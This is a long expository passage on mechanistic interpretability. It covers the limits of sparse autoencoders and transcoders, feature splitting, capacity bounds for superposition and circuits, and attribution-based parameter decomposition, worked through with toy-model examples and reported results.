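Several commenters thought the post's title was too strong. One said that mismatched dictionaries and missed combinations are one problem, in which the autoencoder has found the right information but broken it down differently from the network. That could be useful, since people may want to study a computation at more than one level of detail. In the coloured-shapes example, "red square" and "red circle" together cover everything red, so adding up their effects on later layers gives the effect of red. Checking whether latents affect the output would reveal many that only describe the data, and one could look for x² later in the network. Another commenter noted that in the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations (how fast the output changes as each activation changes) points along the right direction on every input.

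The Apollo researchers answered that all these remedies use information from later layers, which they had already said was necessary. They added that the same defence would work for neurons. Neurons describe a layer's activations without error, and every feature is a combination of them, but the task is to find the right combinations. They also found the common test of changing a feature and watching the output unconvincing, because a direction close to one the network uses would also pass.

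The first and third premises hold up. Even a random network passes on structure from its inputs, and the coloured shapes show that identical activations can serve different computations. The second needs rewording, because the activations in the post's examples do contain the directions that the network uses, but it is hard to pick them out from the many others. The examples don't show how often autoencoders fail at this in practice, and some suspected failures have turned out to be real features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) concludes that latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, such as those that track position in the text, are meaningful. Researchers had wondered whether these latents were artefacts of training.

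The Apollo researchers conceded that they had no conclusive argument that activation-based methods must fail. Their criticism did not cover end-to-end autoencoders, which researchers train to preserve the network's later computation and not just one layer's activations, or transcoders. An account of a network may also need to include activations. One commenter pointed out that knowing exactly how a classifier separates A from B does not reveal whether the classifier is safe until one knows what A and B are, and the weights alone may not settle that.

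### What transcoders add

Transcoders learn to imitate a layer's computation, so they use information about it. Dunefsky and colleagues used transcoders to separate each connection between features into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for all inputs. But data can still shape a transcoder in ways unrelated to the layer. If an MLP only rotates the curve from the first example, a transcoder can learn one latent per segment of the curve and map each segment to its rotated version. The Apollo researchers agreed with a commenter who raised this case.

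Olah (2025) deliberately produced such a failure in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. A transcoder was trained to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input separately. Most inputs were random, but 5% were the same input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a latent that fires on this input and outputs all three 1s together. Using one active latent instead of three lowers the sparsity penalty, but the layer itself doesn't treat the repeated input differently from any other.

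When the first input number increases slightly, only the first output of the real layer rises, whereas the special latent raises all three. Olah added a penalty for such differences in response to small changes, and the special latent disappeared, though some other latents remained slightly off. This informal note covers only a very small example, but it shows that a transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately and still compute it differently.

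Adding information about connections between layers does not always help either. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes dictionaries trained so that latents in different layers have few connections. Many latents and connections were interpretable, but in some cases the dictionaries still missed the direction that mattered for the computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun and colleagues point out that a transcoder's weights are not the network's weights, so an explanation in terms of its latents does not show which of the network's weights to edit.

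### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to split a feature into ever narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for the word "the" in mathematical text. In a larger dictionary, they found several in its place, including one for topology and abstract algebra and another for complex analysis. The network may have these narrow features, which the smaller dictionary combined. Or the narrow latents may be combinations of more basic features, as "red square" combines "red" and "square", and appear only because they make the dictionary sparser.

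*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), an early method for decomposing weights. The paper gives a thought experiment about a layer that multiplies every input by the same d-dimensional matrix, so there is nothing to split. A transcoder can still imitate this layer with more and more latents, each for a narrower range of inputs, and it never reaches a dictionary size where it has to stop.

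For example, a layer with d = 2 might rotate every input by 90 degrees. Four latents that respond to the directions right, up, left and down can reproduce the rotation exactly, but most inputs activate two of them. Another dictionary could have latents for evenly spaced directions and activate only the one nearest to the input. Its error can reach 38% of the output's length with eight latents but never exceeds about 3% with 100, and adding more latents can make it as small as one likes. Training that rewards both accuracy and sparsity therefore favours the larger dictionary, though the layer contains nothing that corresponds to its 100 latents.

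The weights do not divide up this way, because the pieces have to add up to the original matrix. Suppose each of the 100 directions had its own rank-one piece, strong enough to rotate inputs along that direction by itself. Together the pieces would add up to 50 times the rotation. Making each piece 50 times weaker would correct the sum, but then no piece could do its job alone. A single component that contains the whole matrix avoids the problem. (One could also cancel the excess with an extra component equal to −49 times the rotation, but in comments on *Attribution based parameter decomposition*, the post that announced APD, its developers explain that unused components must be harmless whether they are present or not, and this one would not be.)

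At first, this was an argument about what APD should do, without an experiment to support it. In the June 2025 podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, on AXRP, Sharkey described a similar test in which a network compresses its input, rotates it and expands it again. The rotation should come out as one component because every input needs all of it, but Sharkey could not recall whether the team had got this to work. Braun and colleagues later decomposed a language model and measured less splitting than in transcoders.

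Real layers are also not far from the thought experiment. On any one input, a transcoder can apply a linear map whose rank is at most the number of active latents. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) points out that an ordinary ReLU MLP applies a map of relatively high rank. A sparse transcoder must therefore approximate one broad operation with different small sets of latents on different inputs.

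*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the same limit. Their transcoders represented addition as a table of separate facts, with latents for cases such as a 6 plus a 9 giving a last digit of 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that a few simple transformations could do the arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latents with matrices of rank 32 to 512, each switched on for certain inputs. On a middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures imitated the MLP better than transcoders that had used 1,024 times as much computing power, with the same number of active units. The comparison favors the mixtures, since one active matrix can do much more than one active latent, and it was not always clear what a matrix did. Still, the result suggests that much of the splitting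 comes from the form of the transcoder rather than the layer it imitates.

How much splitting matters depends on what the explanation is for. Olah separates explanations that are false from explanations that are true but longer than necessary, and regards the second kind as making a network harder to understand. A hundred latents for a rotation would mostly be of the second kind, because each correctly describes what happens to its own range of inputs. But the difficulty grows quickly. If two connected layers each have ten times as many latents, there are 100 times as many possible connections between them, and most of the additional ones repeat the same information.

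### The geometry of features

Dictionaries also list latents as separate entries, without explaining why some point in similar directions. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an autoencoder whose latent for Einstein has a direction close to those for physics, German things and famous people. They suggest that the Einstein direction is close to the physics one because later layers apply the same physics-related mechanisms to both. If so, finding the mechanisms would explain how the features are arranged.

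One of APD's developers gives a larger example, with 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space. The dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness, and each animal is a mixture of them. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others read the size of any subject, including houses and economies. A dictionary of animals gives the size circuit up to 1,000 small connections, and a dictionary of attributes gives the elephant circuit 50. Putting all 1,050 directions in one dictionary doesn't solve this, because the animals already account for the whole activation and the attributes would account for it a second time. Decomposing the circuits first would let each one have its own reading direction, without requiring all the directions to form one dictionary.

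Some commenters objected that a network like this has no separate concept of an elephant, only a collection of attributes that elephants share. The developer replied that the elephant direction is still special if a circuit reads exactly that direction. They disagree about what counts as a "feature", but both sides could accept the same list of circuits.

The explanation of geometry is still a hypothesis. Sharkey told AXRP that testing it would take either a convincing toy model or a method that works on larger networks. He added that the explanation might "just kick the can down the road", since the mechanisms could have unexplained geometry themselves. Not every reported pattern needs explaining, either. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random directions could produce results similar to those another paper had presented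 as meaningful structure.

### Defining features by mechanisms

Researchers have used the word "feature" for years without agreeing on a definition. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues consider three. The first, any function of the input, makes "cat or car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, a property that people can interpret, excludes concepts that people do not have yet. The third, a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, makes one network's features depend on what a different network would do, and it may exclude features that need several dimensions.

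"Interpretability in Parameter Space", which introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), proposes defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The mechanisms are parameter components that add up to the network's weights, with as few as possible in use on any input and each as simple as possible. APD measures simplicity by rank, so it penalizes the total rank of the components in use on each input.

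Suppose a network has one rank-one mechanism for cats and another for cars, and that cats and cars each appear, independently, in 5% of inputs. If the two mechanisms are separate components, the average rank in use is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. A merged "cat or car" component would generally have rank two and be in use on 9.75% of inputs, for an average of 0.195. Under the definition, "cat" and "car" are therefore features and "cat or car" is not. But if both mechanisms write to the same direction, the merged component has rank one and its average rank in use is 0.0975, slightly less than that of the separate components, so rank alone is not enough to keep the mechanisms separate.

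A network could also have machinery that treats cats and cars alike, in which case "cat or car" is a feature under this definition. An example would be the single neuron that Bricken and colleagues imagined, which lowers the loss by firing in two unrelated situations. This may not satisfy people who want features to be human concepts, but it accurately describes the network.

Some mechanisms have no matching feature. A rotation that the network applies to every input is a step in its algorithm, but no particular property of the input activates it. The definition also assumes that there is a right way to divide the weights into mechanisms. Sharkey had not decided whether ordinary networks have a true decomposition or only a shortest explanation. If there is only a shortest explanation, a network's features depend partly on how one measures length.

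## How many features and how many circuits a network can hold

A transcoder can approximate one rotation with eight latents, a hundred or a million, so the method doesn't determine how many pieces to look for. Counting arguments can at least set upper limits. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, while the number of separate circuits a network can run grows only in proportion to its number of weights.

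### Nearly perpendicular directions

A space of D dimensions can hold at most D exactly perpendicular directions, but far more if small overlaps are acceptable. The overlap of two directions is the dot product of their unit vectors. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Their typical overlap is 1/√D, or about 0.03 in 1,024 dimensions, and the chance that two of them overlap by more than δ is at most 2e^(−δ²D/2). A set of m random directions has about m²/2 pairs. If m is below e^(δ²D/4), the expected number of pairs that overlap by more than δ is less than one, so some choice of m directions has no such pair.

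If δ = 0.2, which allows angles between about 78 and 102 degrees, a space with D = 1,024 dimensions has room for 28,000 directions. Doubling the width squares this number, so 2,048 dimensions have room for about 780 million.

The directions still have to share the available dimensions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic limit: for m arrows of length 1 in D dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs of different arrows add up to at least m(m − D)/D. The pentagon from the toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions, meets this limit exactly, at 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. The fraction of a dimension each feature has to itself is 1 divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the features, including itself. Each feature in the pentagon gets 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5, and the five fractions add up to two dimensions.

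### How many features can be active at once

Storing features is useful only if later layers can read them. If they read a feature with a dot product, every other active feature interferes in proportion to its overlap with the one being read. The interference therefore depends mostly on how many features are active, not on how many the layer can represent.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that every overlap is −½. If only one feature is active, all the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the readout is perfect. If all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel out and the stored point is the origin. The origin also represents no active features, so no readout method can tell the two cases apart.

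Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how wide a layer must be for dot products to recover all m features, to within an error ε, whenever no more than k are active. If no overlap is larger than ε/k, the interference from k features can't add up to more than ε. Putting ε/k in place of δ in the estimate above gives a sufficient width:

D = 4k² ln(m)/ε²

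For a million features, five of them active, and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 5,500 dimensions. Going from a million features to a trillion only doubles this width, but going from five active features to ten quadruples it. Garg and colleagues proved that the width must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(m/k), so no arrangement can do much better. These guarantees cover every possible combination of k features. On a typical input, positive and negative interference partly cancel, and five active features in 1,024 dimensions would produce an error of only about 0.07.

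More elaborate ways of reading features need less width. One searches for the set of feature values with the smallest total strength that could have produced the activations, and needs a width proportional to only k log(m/k). But a neuron doesn't do this search, and Garg and colleagues found that its bias and nonlinearity do not significantly raise the number of features a layer can store. The quadratic width requirement therefore applies to any features the next layer has to use directly.

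They also distinguish the direction that stores a feature from the direction that reads it. Suppose a network stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Reading "cat" along (1, −0.75) and "happy" along (0, 1.25) recovers both without error, because each reading direction is perpendicular to the other feature's storage direction. Two storage directions can therefore overlap heavily without causing interference.

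### Why weights are different

Sparsity lets features share dimensions, because an absent feature has a value of zero and adds nothing to the activation vector. A network's parameter vector, however, is the sum of all its components on every input, including those the input doesn't use.

Suppose a network with N weights has to run T unrelated circuits, each specified by n numbers. If the weights and these numbers have the same precision and Tn is greater than N, there are more possible collections of circuits than possible settings of the weights. At least two collections would then have to use the same weights, and the network would get one of them wrong. For this reason, Braun and colleagues do not expect parameter components to form an overcomplete set, one with more vectors than the space has dimensions.

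The directions that the components read and write can still be overcomplete. In the pentagon network, one can split the two-by-five storage matrix into five components, one per column, which write along five different directions in a plane. But the matrix has ten weights, and as vectors in that ten-dimensional space the components are exactly perpendicular, because no two of them use the same weight.

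Larger matrices have much more room of this kind. The overlap of two rank-one matrices, treated as vectors in parameter space, is the overlap of their reading directions multiplied by the overlap of their writing directions. If both of those overlaps are 0.2, the matrices overlap by only 0.04. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix is a point in a space of 1,048,576 dimensions, so it could be a sum of that many linearly independent rank-one pieces, even though they all read from and write to spaces of just 1,024 dimensions.

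### Bounds for logic gates

The first detailed results on computing in superposition were about logic gates. A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of two on/off features by adding them and subtracting 1. The neuron outputs 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features this way would take 499,500 neurons, one for each pair.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, found a more efficient way to compute whether two features are both on. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To check features A and B, they average all the neurons connected to both. Some of these neurons are also connected to a third active feature and give a wrong value, but if few features are active at once, most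 give the right value and the average is close to correct.

The small errors that remain would grow over many such layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer that pushes values near 0 back towards 0 and values near 1 back towards 1. A network of width D can then run deep circuits with about D^1.5 logic gates in each layer, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

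They also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all the pairwise ANDs approximately readable. A researcher could therefore find "A and B" in the activations of a network that doesn't use it. This gives a mathematical reason to suspect that some of the features autoencoders find play no part in the network's later computation.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to set an upper limit on how many features a network can hold. If a network has to rearrange m on/off features into a prescribed order, there are m! possible orders. Each requires different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(m!) bits. For a million features, that is 18.5 million bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs at least 2.3 million weights, and if they are all in one square matrix, its width must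 be at least 1,520. The same argument applies to networks that compute sets of pairwise ANDs.

In general, a network of width D can compute at most about D²/log D features if its depth and the precision of its weights are fixed. The proof holds for any nonlinearity, and a version of it allows the network to be wrong on some inputs. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It sends both inputs of each AND to that AND's own randomly chosen set of neurons, then removes all the noise from the result so that any number of these steps can be chained.

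The resources this construction needs grow exponentially with the number of features that are active at once. The lower limit on size also applies to almost every task in the family, but not all. For example, leaving a million features in their original order is one of the possible rearrangements, and it takes very little information to specify. A network whose tasks have a lot in common could therefore do more of them than the formula suggests.

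### Packing small networks into a large one

Real circuits do more than compute ANDs. Researchers at Apollo Research extended the idea to arbitrary small networks and asked how many fit into one large network if only a few are in use on any input. Their first design gave each small network a random set of directions in the large network's residual stream and several randomly chosen copies of each of its neurons. They concluded that the number of small networks that fit depends on the total number of parameters, not the number of neurons.

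However, the calculation was wrong for networks with several layers. The noise in a single layer was about as large as estimated, but it grew too fast from one layer to the next. Apollo Research added a correction in 2025 that kept the main conclusion but required a different way of placing the small networks.

The corrected design packs T small networks, or circuits, into a large one with the same number of layers. Each circuit has d neurons per layer and the large network has D, which is fewer than the Td neurons that the circuits have in total. At most z circuits are active on any input. The design works as follows:

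1. Divide each layer of the large network into d groups of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on, so that neurons from the same circuit never share a place.
2. Within its group, give each small neuron S copies. Arrange the copies so that any two circuits have at most one large neuron in common in each group.
3. For each circuit, build a matrix that averages the copies in one layer, multiplies the result by the circuit's own weights and writes the answer to the copies in the next layer. Add up these matrices for all T circuits to get the large network's weights.
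4. Assign the copies afresh in every layer, so that a circuit doesn't keep sharing neurons with the same neighbours.

The design also requires every inactive circuit to output exactly zero, even if a little noise reaches its input. A ReLU can provide this.

An example with D = 1,024, d = 8, T = 512 and one active circuit (z = 1) shows why this requirement matters. The active circuit shares neurons with many inactive ones, so some of its signal leaks into them. For a signal of size 1, the leak is typically √(zd/D), or 0.09. The inactive circuits' weights then carry this noise into the next layer, where some of it reaches the active circuit. Since all 512 circuits can contribute, the noise grows by a factor of √(Td/D), which is 2 here, to about 0.18.

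If nothing stopped it, the noise would double in every later layer and be about 500 times as large after nine more. In the corrected design, neurons that belong only to inactive circuits stay at zero, so noise can pass only through the few neurons that an active circuit is using. Inactive circuits start each layer with a small new leak instead of noise accumulated from earlier layers. The error in the active circuit then grows with the square root of the number of layers, so nine more layers make it about three times as large.

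The typical error in an active circuit is therefore about √(zTd²/D²), apart from this slow growth. It stays small only if T is well below (D/d)²/z. Keeping every circuit accurate on every input lowers the maximum T to roughly (D/d)²/z², again ignoring logarithmic factors.

For D = 1,024 and d = 8, the large network could hold 1,024/8 = 128 circuits side by side, each with its own neurons and no interference. Each circuit has 8 × 8 = 64 weights per layer and the large network has 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576, so the weights of 16,384 circuits, which is 128 squared, would fill it. Together these circuits would have 131,072 neurons per layer, or 128 for every neuron in the large network. But at T = 16,384 the error formula gives exactly 1, so the noise would be as large as the signal. The formula describes how capacity grows with width and does not mean that this design could run 16,384 circuits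 at this size.

### Tests with hand-written weights

The researchers who corrected the design then tested it by writing a network's weights by hand. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, once per layer, but only if an on/off signal was on. The signal was needed because a plain rotation passes on small amounts of noise without reducing it, which would break the requirement that inactive circuits output zero. Each circuit needed four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two to keep the signal close to 0 or 1. The circuits' weights were more alike than the theory had assumed, so the researchers had to embed the average weights separately.

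The network had a width of 1,000 and contained 557 circuits, with six copies of each neuron. Only 250 circuits would have fitted side by side. The vectors had length 1, so an average error of 1 was no better than always guessing the mean. The table gives the number of successive rotations, out of five, for which the circuits beat this baseline.

| Circuits active at once | Rotations, average circuit | Rotations, every circuit |
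|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

The formulas predicted the errors well while the errors were small. In later layers, the noise became strong enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, and these let through more noise, which switched on more neurons. Extra layers for error correction might have delayed this cascade, but these layers can only restore values from a fixed list, such as 0 and 1, and the rotated vectors could point in any direction.

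One of the researchers later estimated that the theory holds when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. At a width of 1,000 and with four neurons per circuit, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that fit side by side. If the same threshold applied to the example with D = 1,024 and d = 8, it would allow about 66 circuits, compared with 128 side by side. Superposition becomes worthwhile in wider networks because the limit grows with the square of the width. At a width of 10,000, still with four neurons per circuit, the threshold would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as fit side by side.

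A separate construction does reach (D/d)² at a small size, under the stricter condition that exactly one circuit is active on each input. It divides the 1,024 neurons into 128 blocks of eight and assigns each circuit an ordered pair of blocks, such as block 3 and block 70, which makes 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs. The input for that circuit starts in block 3. The 64 weights from block 3 to block 70 are the circuit's first weight matrix, and a large negative bias switches off every other block. The next layer uses the circuit's second matrix to go from block 70 back to block 3, and the signal keeps alternating between the two. There is no noise because no other circuit's neurons are on.

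The labels that identify the two blocks need some extra neurons, and loading and unloading the input takes two extra layers. A test with 16,384 random circuits used an early version with 256 label neurons, for a total width of 1,280. A more compact version would need 135 label neurons. The test covered only one layer, but a layer's output has the same format as its input, so further layers should work the same way. The construction does not extend directly to two or more active circuits, and the input has to specify which circuit to run.

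In this example, circuits also share neurons without sharing weights. Each of the 1,024 main neurons in a layer is part of 128 circuits, but each weight between main neurons belongs to only one. Individual neurons are therefore highly polysemantic, even though the circuits' weights are perpendicular components in parameter space.

### From capacity to trained networks

One advantage of parameter decomposition is that the number of independent components is limited by the network itself, not by a dictionary size that a researcher chose. However, this limit can be very high. If a typical circuit used 1,000 weights, a model with a trillion weights could contain a billion circuits. The limit also doesn't help researchers choose among the many possible ways to split the weights.

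Activation-based methods have a limited number of features to find, even though a network can store exponentially many. A feature matters to the network only if some circuit computes or uses it, and circuits take up weights. Adler and Shavit's bound puts the limit near the square of the width. A dictionary with more latents than that must contain some that correspond to no separate computation. For a width of 10,000, the square is 100 million, so the bound does not rule out dictionaries with tens of millions of latents, and it cannot explain the feature splitting that researchers observe in much smaller ones.

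A limit on capacity also doesn't determine how much of that capacity training uses. People chose the weights in the constructions, and gradient descent may never find anything similar. There is some evidence that it can. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions in superposition, but this worked only when the training loss penalized large errors more heavily than the usual squared error does. Apollo Research cautioned that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in a way that would make networks more likely to learn such circuits.

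Language models store an enormous number of facts, but they can need fewer circuits than facts because many facts share an answer. A model that completes both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is" with "Paris" can use one set of neurons for everything that leads to "Paris", instead of two independent circuits that keep their outputs apart. Noise between the two facts then does no harm. Lookups of this kind may also take only a layer or two, so errors have little chance to build up.

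One of APD's developers reported very early evidence, from decomposing GPT-2 Small and similar models, that layers rarely seemed to contain more rank-one pieces than neurons, let alone as many as the square of the number of neurons. The developer expects wider models to have more circuits per neuron, but doubts that any current model comes close to one circuit per weight. If so, people would have far fewer circuits to interpret than the theory allows.

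## Splitting the parameters into a sum of mechanisms

Counting arguments limit how many circuits a network can hold, but they don't locate any. Parameter decomposition tries to locate them by treating all of a network's weights as one long vector, θ, and writing it as a sum:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each parameter component contains a value for every weight in the network, and the components add up to the network's weights. The goal is to choose them so that, for any one input, all but a few can be removed without changing the output. Ideally, each component would be one mechanism.

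### Sums and partitions

A simpler way to isolate part of a network is to apply a pruning mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Dividing a whole network with masks puts each weight in exactly one part, so it fails when two mechanisms need the same weight.

Suppose a linear layer has the weight matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1), and every input is a multiple of either (1, 0) or (1, 1). On (1, 0) the output is (1, 2), which requires both weights in the left column. On (1, 1) the output is (0, 3), which requires both weights in the bottom row. Both kinds of input require the 2 in the bottom left corner, so no partition of the weights can give each kind its own part.

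We can split a weight matrix into a sum of components so that the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) each need only one component. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (2, 1) is the sum of a component with rows (1, −1) and (2, −2) and a component with rows (0, 0) and (0, 3). On (1, 0), the first component outputs (1, 2) and the second outputs zero. On (1, 1), the first outputs zero and the second outputs (0, 3). Both components use the bottom right entry, where their values of −2 and 3 add up to the network's weight of 1.

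Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, found it strange that a mechanism could be three times one weight minus two times another. Sharkey replied that networks often line up partly with their neurons, and that a good method should discover this where it is true without assuming it. Braun and colleagues, who developed APD, add that masks with values between 0 and 1 favour parts that line up with single neurons or weights, which gradient descent, the usual training procedure, doesn't necessarily favour.

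### Why look for mechanisms among the weights

Training changes a network by moving its parameter vector θ, so θ contains whatever the network learns. Mechanisms should lie somewhere between θ, which implements everything the network does, and the zero vector, which implements nothing. Braun and colleagues suggest this could mean that a mechanism is a vector shorter than θ that points partly in the same direction.

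A vector in parameter space can also include weights from several neurons, attention heads or layers. For example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over many layers. Braun and colleagues expect a single vector to implement this fact. Removing that vector should change the output only when the network uses the fact. A vector can also describe a mechanism that acts on several dimensions at once, such as a rotation, and this format applies to any architecture.

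All this assumes that mechanisms combine by addition, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. The theoretical designs that pack small circuits into a large network meet this assumption because they add up one matrix per circuit. Whether trained language models also meet it is an empirical question.

### Three criteria

Infinitely many sums equal θ, so APD imposes three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the components add up to the network's weights. Without this, they could be new networks that produce the right outputs by other means, as a transcoder can.
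- Minimality: each input needs as few components as possible. Without this, one could split the network into single neurons. These pieces are simple and add up correctly, but a typical input might need a large share of them.
- Simplicity: each component has as low a total rank as possible. Without this, the whole network could be one component. It would match the weights exactly, and every input would need only one component.

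Braun and colleagues also require the output to stay the same when any combination of unused components is partly or wholly removed. Without this rule, someone could build small specialist networks, each good at one task and unrelated to how the original network works, and add a filler component equal to θ minus all the specialists. The components would sum to exactly θ, and a single specialist would be enough for any input. With 100 components there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations, so APD can't check them all and relies on an estimate.

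A decomposition also depends on the inputs. Filan compared the problem to taking apart a car whose speedometer and steering wheel are both in use whenever the car is moving. If the two always operate together, separating them doesn't simplify anything. Sharkey agreed that finding every mechanism requires inputs varied enough to tell the mechanisms apart. In the car example, the brakes are easier to separate because removing them makes no difference until the driver needs to stop.

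### The training loop

APD starts with random components and adjusts them by gradient descent. Each round works as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs, and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. Use the gradients to give every component an attribution, an estimate of how much the output would change without it.
3. Keep the components with the highest attributions, an average of k per input, and add them up.
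4. Run the network again with this sum as its weights, and compare the output with the original.
5. Adjust the components to reduce the difference in outputs, the difference between θ and the sum of all components, and the complexity of the components in use.

The attribution of component c on input x is

A_c(x) = √( (1/d) Σₒ (gₒ · P_c)² )

where d is the number of outputs and gₒ is the gradient of output o. The dot product gₒ · P_c estimates the effect of removing the component by assuming that the output changes in a straight line. This can go badly wrong, for instance when an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one position, and later methods replaced it.

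In the two-by-two layer above, the estimate is exact because the layer is linear, so gₒ · P_c is what component c adds to output o. On the input (2, 2), the components contribute (0, 0) and (0, 6), so their attributions are 0 and √(36/2) ≈ 4.2. With k = 1, APD keeps the second component and the output is still (0, 6).

On the input (4, 1), the contributions are (3, 6) and (0, 3), with attributions of about 4.7 and 2.1. Keeping only the first component gives (3, 6) instead of (3, 9). Training would then change the first component to reduce this error, which usually also raises its attribution on similar inputs. If such inputs were common, training would produce a different split. APD specialises components in this way without being given the tasks.

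In step 3, APD ranks attributions across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more components than others. It doesn't decompose biases, but treats them as one extra component that is always in use. In some experiments, the second run also has to match some of the original network's internal activations, because a component could otherwise learn to produce the right output through a different computation from the original network's.

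### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon network from the toy model of superposition is small enough to work through by hand. With its five arrows as the columns of a matrix W, it computes:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The natural mechanisms are the five columns, each a separate rank-one component. Component 1 holds the first column, component 2 the second, and so on. In this case the components also form a partition.

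Suppose the columns have length 1.2, the bias is −0.45 and only feature 1 is present, at strength 1. Before the bias, the network computes 1.44 for feature 1, about 0.44 for each of its two neighbours and about −1.16 for each of the other two. Adding the bias and applying ReLU gives 0.99 for feature 1 and zero for the rest. With component 1 alone, the values before the bias are 1.44 and four zeros, and the output is the same, because the other four components added only interference that the bias and ReLU removed.

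When features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength, the whole network wrongly outputs about 0.44 for the absent feature 2, which lies between them, and zero for everything else. Components 1 and 3 alone output zero for everything. Reproducing the error also requires component 2, because its column reads feature 2 out of the two-dimensional space. A component can therefore be in use when its feature is absent.

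Such coincidences are rare because each feature is present only 5% of the time. Inputs therefore need about 0.25 of these components on average. Singular value decomposition can split W into only two pieces and would need both whenever any feature is present, which averages about 0.45 pieces per input.

Braun and colleagues ran APD on a trained network of this kind and on a larger one with 40 features in 10 dimensions. They compared each column of W with the corresponding column of the best-matching component.

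| Toy model | Average cosine similarity | Average length relative to W |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

A cosine similarity of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of about 4 degrees, so the directions are almost exactly right. However, the components are too short, by about 11% in the small model and 6.5% in the large one. The components still sum to W, so the missing part of each column must be in other components. APD successfully decomposed the small model only when the researchers computed attributions from the components' own network instead of the original, a change that didn't help elsewhere.

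### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

The next test was meant to be harder, with neurons shared between functions. The network receives 100 numbers between −1 and 1, each nonzero only 1% of the time, and has to output xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each. A fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. One MLP with 50 neurons reads from the stream and writes back to it, and the transpose of the embedding matrix then maps the stream to the outputs.

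The trained network treated all 100 inputs about equally and spread each over several neurons, which Braun and colleagues called compressed computation. It achieved a lower loss than the obvious strategy of giving 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignoring the rest.

APD started with 130 components for the MLP because some components "die" during training, meaning that no input activates them any more. For each of the 100 inputs, APD found a component that used largely the same neurons as the original network. These components overlap in the weights they use because the embedding mixes the inputs, so partitioning the weights would not have worked.

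The researchers tested whether unused components really were unused by removing a random half of the components on each run. The error rose only slightly when they spared the components for the inputs that were present, but a great deal when they removed those too. This is a stronger test than keeping only the top k, because it covers many combinations that training never used.

However, the errors fell into two clusters. Some components did most of the work for one function and part of the work for another, so removing them did harm whenever the second function was needed. The choice of k made this hard to avoid:

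- With k = 1.28, there were nearly always at least as many components in use as inputs present. The spare ones took over part of a function, and some functions ended up divided among several components.
- With k = 1, there was less of this division, but more components carried two complete functions, because some batches had more inputs present than components allowed.

A two-layer version split the 50 neurons evenly between two MLPs. APD started with 200 components and again found some that each matched a single function, now using neurons in both layers. More components combined two functions than in the one-layer model. Limiting each component to rank one in every matrix stopped components from carrying two complete functions, and almost stopped single functions from being split across several components.

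Braun and colleagues also wrote a two-layer network by hand to compute four functions, each with ten neurons and a switch to turn it on. APD separated the functions only approximately, and some of the output weights for two of them ended up in the wrong components. Small changes in settings gave very different results, and the researchers say they picked this example from many runs.

Filan objected that these tests were mostly about representing features, with one mechanism per input feature, whereas a real network might need several mechanisms for one feature or have mechanisms unrelated to any feature. Sharkey shared the concern and said the team chose such tasks because the right answer was easy to know.

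### Whether the toy network computes in superposition

Even the right answer for compressed computation was uncertain. Braun and colleagues avoided the established term "computation in superposition" because they suspected their network depended less on sparse inputs than it should under the theory. In June 2025, Sharkey still described the experiments on this point as inconclusive.

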